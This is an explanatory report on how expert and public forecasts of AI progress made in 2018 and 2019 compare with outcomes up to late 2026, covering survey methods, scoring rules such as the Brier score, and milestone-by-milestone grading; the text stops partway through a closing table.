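# How forecasts of AI progress and policy made in 2018 and 2019 turned out

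## Who forecast AI in 2018 and 2019, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of when machines will manage some task, when governments will regulate them, or what harm they will do. People made many around 2018 and 2019, and by the end of 2026 enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare a good share of the predictions with what happened. On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco company OpenAI announced a system called GPT-2.

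GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, with reasonable results about half the time on familiar subjects. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on a test of common-sense reading where people score above 92%. In 2019, AI could beat the best human Go players and was improving fast on language benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), but Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) recorded weaker results on reasoning.

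### The forecasters

The most systematic forecasts come from surveys of researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who published at two such conferences in 2015 and heard back from about a fifth. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. They also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

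The survey belongs in a record of 2018 and 2019, even though its fieldwork dates from 2016, because the paper came out in a journal in 2018 and later surveys compared their results with it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, called it "widely discussed". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed the same respondents again in 2019 and asked a new sample about 18 of the old milestones. Someone who asked in 2019 what AI experts expected would most likely have been given the 2016 numbers.

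Unusually, Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about the next three years in their own survey, alongside the long-range ones, to test whether the experts could forecast at all. These covered topics such as driverless cars and whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

In June 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, had a polling firm ask American adults when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and which problems with AI would affect people within ten years. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about AI, geopolitics and many other topics.

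Companies, governments and campaigners also made forecasts, though they rarely used numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 post listed four expected uses, such as writing assistants and better dialogue agents, and four misuses, such as misleading news articles and automated spam. It gave no dates or probabilities, so a reader can check whether these things happened but cannot compute a score. The same is true of a government's promise of a law, or a campaigner's warning of what will happen without one, unless it includes a date.

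Individual commentators were often more exact. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviewed it every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explains that most of them take the form "no earlier than" some year, a few take the form "by" some year, and the rest are "not in my lifetime", which he sets at 2050. A no-earlier-than prediction is right even if the event never happens, so it is much safer than a "by" prediction with the same year. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later co-wrote the GPT-2 post, attached a percentage to each of his forecasts for 2017 and scored them himself in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

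| Source | When the forecasts were made | Who made them | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 (in a journal, 2018) | 352 researchers | Dates and probabilities for HLMI and 32 milestones |
| Brundage | Early 2017 | One researcher | Yes-or-no statements with percentages |
| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | One roboticist | "No earlier than" and "by" years |
| Center for the Governance of AI | 6–14 June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Chances within a stated period |
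| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 conference attendees | Dates for AI doing 50%, 90% or 99% of paid human tasks |
| OpenAI | February 2019 | One company | Lists of uses and misuses, undated |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, some in March 2020 | 296 researchers, plus 49 from the 2016 survey | Dates and probabilities for HLMI and 22 milestones |
| Metaculus | Continuously | Thousands of volunteers | Probabilities that users can revise until a question closes |

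### Two ways to ask, and many ways to average

The 2016 and 2019 surveys used two forms of question and gave each respondent one of them. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that it would happen within, say, 10, 20 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, because both pick out points on a single rising curve that gives the chance that the event has happened by each date.

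Researchers give different forecasts for the same event depending on whether they are asked when it will reach a given probability or how probable it is by a given date. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, while other respondents, asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. Levermore (2023), who graded the survey's milestones, found a similar gap for a song that reaches the US Top 40. The first form put an even chance at ten years, and the second gave a 27.5% chance within ten years. Nobody has established which form gives more accurate forecasts.

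An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, and the method of combining them slightly affects the result. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe the curves, because a few extreme respondents can shift an average a lot. Reworking the 2016 answers by the second method gives an even chance of HLMI by 2058, compared with about 2061 by the first. Both methods use curves that eventually rise to 100%, so neither can represent an answer of "never". That omission matters because 15 of the 164 people who completed the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, and some of them explained that they meant "never".

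A forecast is too early if it predicted the event sooner than it happened, and too late if it predicted the event later. The usual words are "optimistic" and "pessimistic", but they are confusing for AI because someone who expects a technology soon may well dread it.

### Scoring rules

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for that forecast is

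(p − o)²

and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. Lower is better. Zero means that the forecaster was certain and right every time.

A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, whatever happens. One who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 100% scores about 0.33, because the average of p² over that range is one third. Any forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

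Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2022 and a 50% chance by the end of 2026, and it happens in 2024. The first forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 because the event had not happened by the end of 2022. The second scores (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 because it had happened by the end of 2026. The average is 0.13. Judged by the year the forecaster gave even odds, the forecast was two years too late. But it is hard to call the 50% forecast a mistake, since half of all events with a true 50% chance should happen.

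Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds can't expect a perfect score, because outcomes depend partly on luck. If an event has chance p and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%. Saying some other number q adds (q − p)² to the expected score, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe (statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper"). Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because some sets are harder. Brundage, for example, included a 95% forecast that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017, which he called a freebie. It scored 0.0025 and lowered his average.

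The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so certainty in the right answer scores 0 and everything else scores below 0. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterward. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.99% for an event that then fails to happen increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to just under 1, but it doubles the log penalty.

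The answer to many questions is a date or a quantity. For these, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score, which treats "when will it happen?" as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it will happen by each possible date, and averages their Brier scores. The forecaster in the example would lose a little for every month before the event in which the curve was above zero, and for every month afterwards in which it was below 100%.

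The continuous score is attractive because it gives near misses only a small penalty. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that people thought likely by 7 July but that happened on 14 July. A yes-or-no score for 7 July treats this as a failure, while the continuous score adds a week's worth of penalty. The 0.25 yardstick does not apply to the continuous score, however. On the AI questions that Metaculus examined, a forecast spread evenly over the whole permitted range scored 0.172. Scores also depend on the width of that range, because adding a century of dates by which everybody agrees the event will have happened improves everybody's average.

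### Deciding what happened

All of these formulas take the outcome o as known. Resolution is the step that determines o by applying the question's stated rules to what happened. Rules written in advance often fail to cover the actual events.

Brundage had this problem with Atari games, then a common test for AI. On the scale he used, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional game tester. He had given an 80% chance that the best system's median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best result with comparable resources was 223%. His forecast did not mention computing power, so he marked it true, along with two related Atari forecasts he had made at 60%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist he consulted, thought all three would be false if computing power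 were held equal.

Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22 for the year. Recalculating from the eleven forecasts he resolved gives 0.21. Counting the three Atari forecasts as false instead gives 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. The two calculations differ only in how those three forecasts are judged. He was strict in judging another forecast. He had expected a bot using deep learning to finish in the top three of a tournament in the strategy game StarCraft, and he counted this as false because one finished fourth.

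The researcher surveys have a deeper version of this problem. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible for years without anyone doing it. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to "achieved and made public" so that outsiders could tell whether a milestone had been reached.

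Their own example is a contest in which programs play new levels of the game Angry Birds against people. By 2022 no program had beaten the best human players. That settles the 2019 version of the question up to that date, but not the 2016 version, because the entrants were mostly academic groups and a large lab might have succeeded. The contest's organisers suspected that a large lab would have failed too, but nobody could check. When Levermore graded the 2016 milestones in 2023, he counted a task as feasible by a given date only if someone had publicly done it within a year of that date. As he says, this probably undercounts the feasible tasks.

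The change of wording also affects comparisons between the surveys. Something can't be achieved before it becomes possible, so an earlier date from the 2019 respondents than from the 2016 respondents means that researchers' expectations had moved. A later date may only mean that the 2019 respondents were allowing time for somebody to actually do it.

### Why one event, or one survey, settles so little

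Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single event cannot test this, because either result is compatible with any probability other than 0 or 100%. In the example above, a rival who had said with complete certainty that the event would come after 2022 and before the end of 2026 would have scored a perfect 0, against the first forecaster's 0.13. The rival may have known something, or may make every forecast with the same certainty, which only a long run of other forecasts would show.

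Judging calibration takes a longer run of forecasts than one might think. Levermore had only seven milestones in the group given an even chance or better, and one in the group given 90%. If seven events each have a true 50% chance, two or fewer, or five or more, will happen about 45% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often look badly off.

The 2016 survey's 32 milestones are not independent tests. Three of them involve answering questions in ordinary language, whether the questions are easily searchable, factual but open-ended, or without a definite answer. One good language model reaches all three at roughly the same time, and Levermore marked all three as reached. He also found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, so the errors cluster by field. The respondents overlap too, since each was given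 four of the tasks at random, so one person's forecasts count toward several milestones. People from the same two conferences have also probably read the same papers and shared the same enthusiasms.

A standard formula estimates how much information is lost when outcomes are correlated. If every pair among n outcomes has correlation r, their average is about as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. If r were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the average of 32 milestones would be about as informative as the average of 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.2), or about 4.4, independent ones.

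When Metaculus defended its record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, it assumed that the questions resolved independently. Under that assumption, it simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd and found that the crowd would still score worse than the site's actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. If the questions tend to go the same way, even a perfect crowd's scores will vary more than that, and a single good or bad total is weaker evidence about the forecasters. For the same reason, adding the 2019 survey to the 2016 one helps less than it seems to. Eighteen of its 22 milestones also appeared in the 2016 survey, and one unexpected burst of progress in language models would make the forecasts in both surveys too late.

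## How accurate were researchers' dates for particular tasks?

The milestone questions can be checked sooner than any other part of the researcher surveys. Grace and colleagues noted in their paper that respondents gave at least even odds to 20 of the 32 milestones being reached within ten years, so the results would show how reliable the experts were. Those ten years ended in the early summer of 2026. On average the dates have been fairly accurate, with errors in both directions. Several games took longer than the researchers expected, writing and coding mostly came sooner, and the dates for mathematics were decades too late.

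### Who answered, and what they were asked

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about AI had no special reason to answer. Respondents had spent slightly less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. Between 24 and 52 people dated each milestone, split between the two question forms, so many of the medians below are based on fewer than 20 people.

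For the late-2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 responses and kept 296, mostly dropping people who had skipped the forecasting questions. Each person dated three milestones, for an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone. The paper gives a total of 22 milestones, 18 old and four new, but its tables include dates for five new ones. Apart from driverless cars, the new milestones and the years by which respondents gave them a 50% chance of being achieved were finding a serious flaw in widely used software (2025), beating human speed records in open-world video games (2025 or 2026), winning the final of a top hacking contest (2028) and assembling an IKEA chair faster than a typical person (2029).

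Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which allows for a delay before somebody does the task, and they also reworded some of the tasks. They made the history essay harder by changing it from high-school level to ten pages for a college class, and the Lego-building task easier by letting the robot use specialized hardware. The 2019 wording required a song or novel to reach the US Top 40 or the *New York Times* bestseller list, while the 2016 wording required only that it be good enough to do so.

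### Which dates moved between 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues report that the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved by 29 years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, may explain the change for the novel.

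The count of 13 depends on how one combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a median curve, but in a supplementary table they also averaged the curves, as Grace and colleagues had done. The dates below are the years by which each method gives a task an even chance of being achieved. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 dates, so these differ from those in the original paper.

| Task | 2016, median curve | 2019, median curve | 2016, averaged curves | 2019, averaged curves |
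|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | 2019.4 | 2021.7 |
| Phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | 2024.7 | 2026.2 |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | 2022.1 | 2025.8 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | 2024.4 | 2025.8 |
| History essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | 2026.0 | 2026.3 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.2 |
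| Transcribe speech | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | 2024.3 | 2025.0 |
| Recognize an object from one image | 2031.1 | 2030.5 | 2025.9 | 2028.0 |
| Write simple Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 2024.7 | 2027.6 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2033.1 | 2029.3 | 2026.6 | 2027.0 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | 2025.3 | 2023.0 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.8 | 2023.0 |
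| Assemble any Lego set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | 2024.8 | 2026.8 |
| Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | 2027.9 | 2028.0 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2041.1 | 2034.6 | 2031.3 | 2030.8 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | 2059.8 | 2041.8 |
| Bestselling novel | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | 2049.5 | 2034.8 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | 2050.3 | 2031.8 |

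With averaged curves, only seven of the 18 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. The dates for the Putnam, the novel and the theorems moved at least 11 years earlier with either method, so researchers in 2019 seem to have expected the hardest intellectual tasks much sooner. Of the other 15 dates, four moved earlier with both methods and five moved later with both. For the remaining six (transcription, recognizing an object from one image, Python, explaining moves, Lego and the Top 40 song), the direction depends on the method.

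Even on the median curve, the five tasks that moved later are the five that the 2016 respondents had dated earliest. Allowing time for someone to do the task could explain this. So could chance, because extreme answers from small samples tend to move toward the middle in a repeat survey.

The statistical evidence for a shift is also weak. Zhang and colleagues found significant shifts for only three milestones (Putnam, Atari and grouping images), and only on one of their two tests. When asked to name years for given probabilities, the 41 people with milestone forecasts who had also answered in 2016 gave somewhat later dates than they had before. The 2019 survey's earlier dates therefore came from different researchers, and there is no sign that individuals moved their own forecasts earlier.

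A change in the years offered could also have pulled the dates forward. In 2016, the form of the question that asked for chances by fixed years used 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2019 it used one, five and ten years, which may have made ten years feel like a long time. The median chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years rose from 5% to 50%. The other form asked how many years it would take to reach each of three probabilities, which were the same in both surveys. Its median wait for an even chance also fell, from 35 years to 12.5, so the change in years offered is not the whole explanation.

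The individual forecasts behind these medians also varied widely. In 2019, the 22 people who estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone gave dates from 4 to 400 years away.

### Two gradings from 2023

Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 dates with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it with up to a year of work, so he scored the respondents' forecasts for the first 5.5 years. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which they had given a date. For example, a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten counted as a 10% forecast.

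He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Recalculating the score from his table shows that most of the penalty came from forecasts that were too late, and most of those involved language. Six tasks had been achieved even though he had rounded their probabilities to 10%: making a new video of a filmed scene, transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game. Each adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total, so together they account for 4.86 out of 6.80. Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives the score of 0.21.

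Levermore also asked whether the researchers would have done better with earlier or later dates across the board:

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 in his summary, 0.27 in his main text |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

He took this as slight evidence in favour of the researchers' dates. The rounding makes the test cruder than it looks. Four tasks had an even-odds date exactly five years out, and laundry had one at 5.5 years. Multiplying every wait by 1.2 pushes all five past the cut-off and drops their probabilities from 50% to 10%. A small change in the dates can therefore change the scores a lot. The scores would change more smoothly if he had read the probabilities off a curve.

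He also shuffled the dates randomly among the tasks once and got 0.31. The researchers seem to have known something about the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks, though a single shuffle is weak evidence.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same forecasts in 2023 and gave a year for each success. He accepted Levermore's ten successes and added the high-school essay. His grades are not fully independent of Levermore's, since the two had discussed their verdicts. He concluded that the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late, with no consistent bias.

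The six forecasts that were too late are easy to find in his table, and they are the same six that worsened Levermore's score. The six that were too early are harder to identify. Five tasks had passed their even-odds year and remained undone: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and laundry. Translation was due in 2023 itself, and sorting long lists and answering factual questions came a year after their dates. Between five and eight forecasts were therefore too early, depending on how near misses are counted. Even the six that were too late are debatable, because two later tables in the same essay, on a 2022 repeat of the survey, list transcription and the new video of a scene as still undone.

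Alexander was also impressed that the experts had missed their "90% confidence interval" only once, on Angry Birds. The range he used runs from the year by which they gave a milestone a 10% chance to the year by which they gave it a 90% chance, so it is an 80% interval. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would eventually see about one milestone in five fall outside it, or about six of the 32. By early 2023, only three of the 90% dates had passed, those for poker, grouping images and Angry Birds, and one miss out of three is a much less impressive record than one out of 32.

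Zhang and colleagues did their own count and found that two of the 2016 milestones had happened by 1 January 2022. The program Pluribus won at poker in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.9 milestones would have happened by January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven, so the shortfall could easily have been due to chance.

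Alexander's table has four successes by the same date, and only poker is on both lists. He also counted the tasks of writing Python, grouping images and making a new video of a scene. He did not count Atari, perhaps because he describes the task as beating the best human players, while the survey asked only about beating professional game testers. Zhang and colleagues accepted that several milestones might already be feasible, but did not know of anyone who had tested the newest language models on them. Careful graders working from the same questions can therefore differ by half the total and disagree about most of the tasks counted.

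### What had happened by December 2026

The grades in this part are the author's own. The clearest change since 2023 is in the Putnam results. On 6 December 2025 the company Axiom had its theorem-proving program, AxiomProver, attempt that year's paper. An official proctor supplied the problems as each half of the exam began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the program solved all 12 problems on its own, eight of them within the exam time. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's public collection of the proofs, records that the other four took a few more days. The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so checking them does not depend on a human marker's judgment.

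The milestone counts as met in December 2025, although eight solutions within the time limit may not have matched the best students. The survey asked for performance equal to the best entrants and set no time limit, and no entrant can solve more than 12 problems. AI Impacts gives the median even-odds date from 2016 as 35 years away, or 2051, which was about 25 years too late. The 2019 date was nearly five years too late. The 2016 respondents had put even a 10% chance at 15 years, or 2031, so the result came before their 80% interval began. In both surveys, it also came before the even-odds dates of at least three-quarters of the people who named one.

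The theorem milestone is the hardest to grade because AI must both think of theorems that top journals would publish and "routinely and autonomously" prove them. On proving theorems, Scientific American describes a trial on research mathematics in which the best system scored six or seven out of 10. That system used a main language model that could consult others when it got stuck. In some cases, the queries in the trial cost almost $1,000.

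In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, amid a run of AI results. Any leading journal would want a proof of that kind. But people posed those problems, so solving them doesn't show whether AI can routinely come up with theorems worth proving. That part of the task remains open, while the proving part counts as met in 2026, about 40 years before the even-odds date of 2066 forecast in 2016 and 18 years before the one forecast in 2019.

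The 2016 survey also asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2026. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. The Associated Press reported the result, citing a post by the development zone where the race began. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) adds that the robot navigated by itself.

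Nobody timed the robot against elite runners over 5 km, but it covered 21.1 km in 3,026 seconds. That is 143 seconds per kilometre, or just under 12 minutes for 5 km, while the best men need close to 13. Since the question was about feasibility, the milestone counts as met, weeks before the date by which researchers gave it even odds.

Only 6 of the 21 robots in the previous year's race finished (Smithsonian magazine, 2026), so anyone grading the forecast in 2025 might well have called it much too early. Verdicts on the remaining tasks may be out of date in the same way, since the latest are Levermore's from February 2023. A "not met" from that date is good evidence that a forecast for 2020 or 2021 was too early, but it is no evidence that the task was still undone at the end of 2026.

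| Task | Even odds, 2016 survey | Even odds, 2019 survey | Latest verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 2051 | 2031 | Met, December 2025 (Axiom) | About 25 and 5 years too late |
| Journal theorems | 2066 | 2044 | Proving met, 2026; inventing theorems open | About 40 and 18 years too late on proving |
| Transcription | 2026 | 2025 | Met by 2022 (Alexander) | About 4 and 3 years too late |
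| 5 km race | 2026 | Not asked | Met, April 2026, judged by pace (Associated Press) | On time |
| Reading aloud | 2026 | 2025 | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | Unknown |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2031 | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | Unknown |
| Lego | 2026 | 2028 | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | Unknown |
| Laundry | 2021 | 2026 | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | 2016 date at least a year too early |
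| StarCraft | 2021 | Not asked | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | At least a year too early |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2023 | Not met in February 2023 (Levermore) | 2016 date at least two years too early |

The 2016 dates in this table are the median answers of the people who named years, and the 2019 dates come from the median curve. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close on the StarCraft task in 2019, reaching the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but it did not beat the best players.

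Five of the 2019 forecasts concern tasks that kept much the same wording and have a known completion date: Atari, transcription, Python, grouping images and the Putnam. All five forecasts were too late, by roughly three to seven years. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecasts were generally too late, because the list includes only completed tasks and so leaves out any that are running behind schedule.

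### Scoring the ten-year probabilities

Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in May and June 2026. The 32 median chances that AI Impacts lists add up to 12.9 expected successes. At least 14 tasks had been achieved by the deadline. Levermore counted ten, Alexander judged that the essay task had been met, Zhang and colleagues judged the same of Atari, and the other two were the Putnam and the race. The table sorts all 32 tasks by field, with the ten-year chance in brackets. The theorem milestone counts as open because djbinder's count covers the months after the deadline.

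| Field | Met by mid-2026 | Open: no verdict since 2023, or only partly met | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | Sorting long lists (50%), Python (50%), factual questions (50%), open-ended questions (50%), questions with no settled answer (40%), school essay (25%) | Translation (50%), phone banking (40%), translation learned from subtitled films (30%), translation of a newly discovered language (20%), bestselling novel (1%) | 4.1 | 6 of 11 |
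| Mathematics and physics | Putnam (5%) | Physics of a virtual world (20%), journal theorems (5%) | 0.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Images, speech and music | Transcription (65%), grouping images (50%), new video of a scene (50%) | Song in a given artist's style (60%), reading aloud (50%), Top 40 song (27.5%), recognizing an object from one image (25%) | 3.3 | 3 of 7 |
| Games | Poker (70%), all Atari games (50%), explaining moves (30%) | Angry Birds (90%), StarCraft (70%), half of Atari after 20 minutes (40%), an unfamiliar game after 10 minutes (25%), Go with only as much practice as a person (10%) | 3.9 | 3 of 8 |
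| Physical tasks | 5 km race (30%) | Lego (57.5%), laundry (55%) | 1.4 | 1 of 3 |

A full Brier score would need outcomes for all 18 open tasks. The 14 successes add 4.77 to the sum of squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If none of the other 18 had happened, they would add 3.50, for a score of 8.26 / 32, or 0.26. Always answering 50% would have done about as well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these same probabilities would expect to score about 0.20. The Putnam alone accounts for nearly half of the gap between 0.26 and 0.20, since a 5% forecast of something that happens adds 0.90 to the sum.

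The open tasks could change the score a lot. It would be 0.21 if the five with better than even odds (Angry Birds, StarCraft, Lego, laundry and the song in an artist's style) were the only open tasks that had happened, and 0.45 if all the open tasks except those five had happened. If instead the seven open tasks in language, speech, images and music that do not depend on a sales chart had happened, the total would be 21 tasks against 12.9 expected, and the score would be 0.31.

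The other half of the respondents were asked for the year by which each task would have a given chance of being achieved. By their medians, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance by mid-2026, and nine of these had at least a 90% chance. Using Levermore's rounding, that implies 18 successes. At least 14 tasks were achieved, so this half's forecasts may have been too early, while the first half's were slightly too late. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two forms, so there is no reason to expect that one half knew more about AI than the other.

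The score for the people who named years depends largely on five tasks that they gave a 90% chance and that AI had not yet done in February 2023: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Assuming AI had managed none of the long shots by mid-2026, these respondents would score 0.18 if it had managed all five tasks and 0.30 if it had managed none.

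### Text and mathematics against games and physical tasks

The researchers expected about four successes in language and code, and there were at least six. In mathematics and physics they expected almost none, and there was at least one, with many proofs soon after. In games they expected 3.9 and there were three, including explaining moves, which is really a language task.

The mathematics results greatly widen the gap that Levermore found in 2023 between text and coding on one side and games and robotics on the other. The race narrows it, but running fast along a road is a different skill from handling cloth or small plastic bricks, so success at running does not show that the other two are close.

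Alexander suggests that the researchers were mostly rating how hard a task sounds. They put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about 50 years away. The errors fit this explanation, because how hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Angry Birds is a children's game and any shop assistant can fold a shirt, so both got early dates. Few people can do well on the Putnam, so it got a late one.

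When a task is achieved also depends on how much effort goes into it. Academic groups had won the Angry Birds contest in most years, as Zhang and colleagues noted, while language models attracted enormous investment. A researcher dating these tasks in 2016 had to guess where the money would go as well as what the methods could do. The word "feasible" was meant to remove the need to guess about money, but graders can only see what somebody has built.

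## Can forecasts of human-level AI be scored yet?

The surveys that asked when AI would fold laundry and win the Putnam competition also asked when it would be able to do all, or nearly all, of the work people do. This is called HLMI, and each survey defines it differently. The years by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving are all still in the future, so these forecasts can't be properly scored yet. In the meantime, Alexander suggests checking how the same people did on nearer events, whether their answers are consistent with one another, and how those answers have changed. On nearer events, the forecast dates were about right on average but badly wrong for some milestones.

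### The dates people gave

Zhang and colleagues found that the 289 researchers who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2019 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Combining the 2016 answers in the same way gives 2058, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 49 people who answered in both years moved further. Their even-odds date for HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, in the roughly three years between surveys. This could also be chance (p = 0.10 on one test and 0.11 on another), and answers to the two question forms shifted in opposite directions. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who named years for fixed probabilities, the median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40, moving the date from 2063 to 2059. OpenAI had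 announced GPT-2 seven months before this survey began, but these researchers did not conclude as a group that human-level AI was much closer.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, rather than using terms such as "human-level". In summer 2018 their median respondent gave AI an even chance of handling half of those tasks within 10 years (2028), 90% of them within 25 years (2043) and 99% within 50 years (2068). The forecast for 90% of tasks was 7.5 years later if a single system had to do them, instead of a collection of specialized ones.

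The American public expected HLMI far sooner. In the June 2018 poll by the Center for the Governance of AI, the median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The mean for 2028 was also 54%, so the figure is not the result of a few extreme answers. When the pollsters combined the answers using the method Grace and colleagues used for researchers, they got a 50% chance by 2026. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a 50% chance by 2028, nearly the same as everyone else.

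Some of the most eminent people in the field were at the other extreme. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) interviewed 23 of them and asked each for the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined. The other 18 gave years from 2029 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Rodney Brooks), with a mean of 2099 and a median of about 2093. Ten of the 18 answers were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years from 2018, so many of them probably picked a round number.

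For comparison, an older survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and got dates between 2040 and 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose attendees might be expected to think it close. Walsh ran a larger survey, in which the median date was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

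### What each group meant

| Forecasters | Asked in | What AI must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
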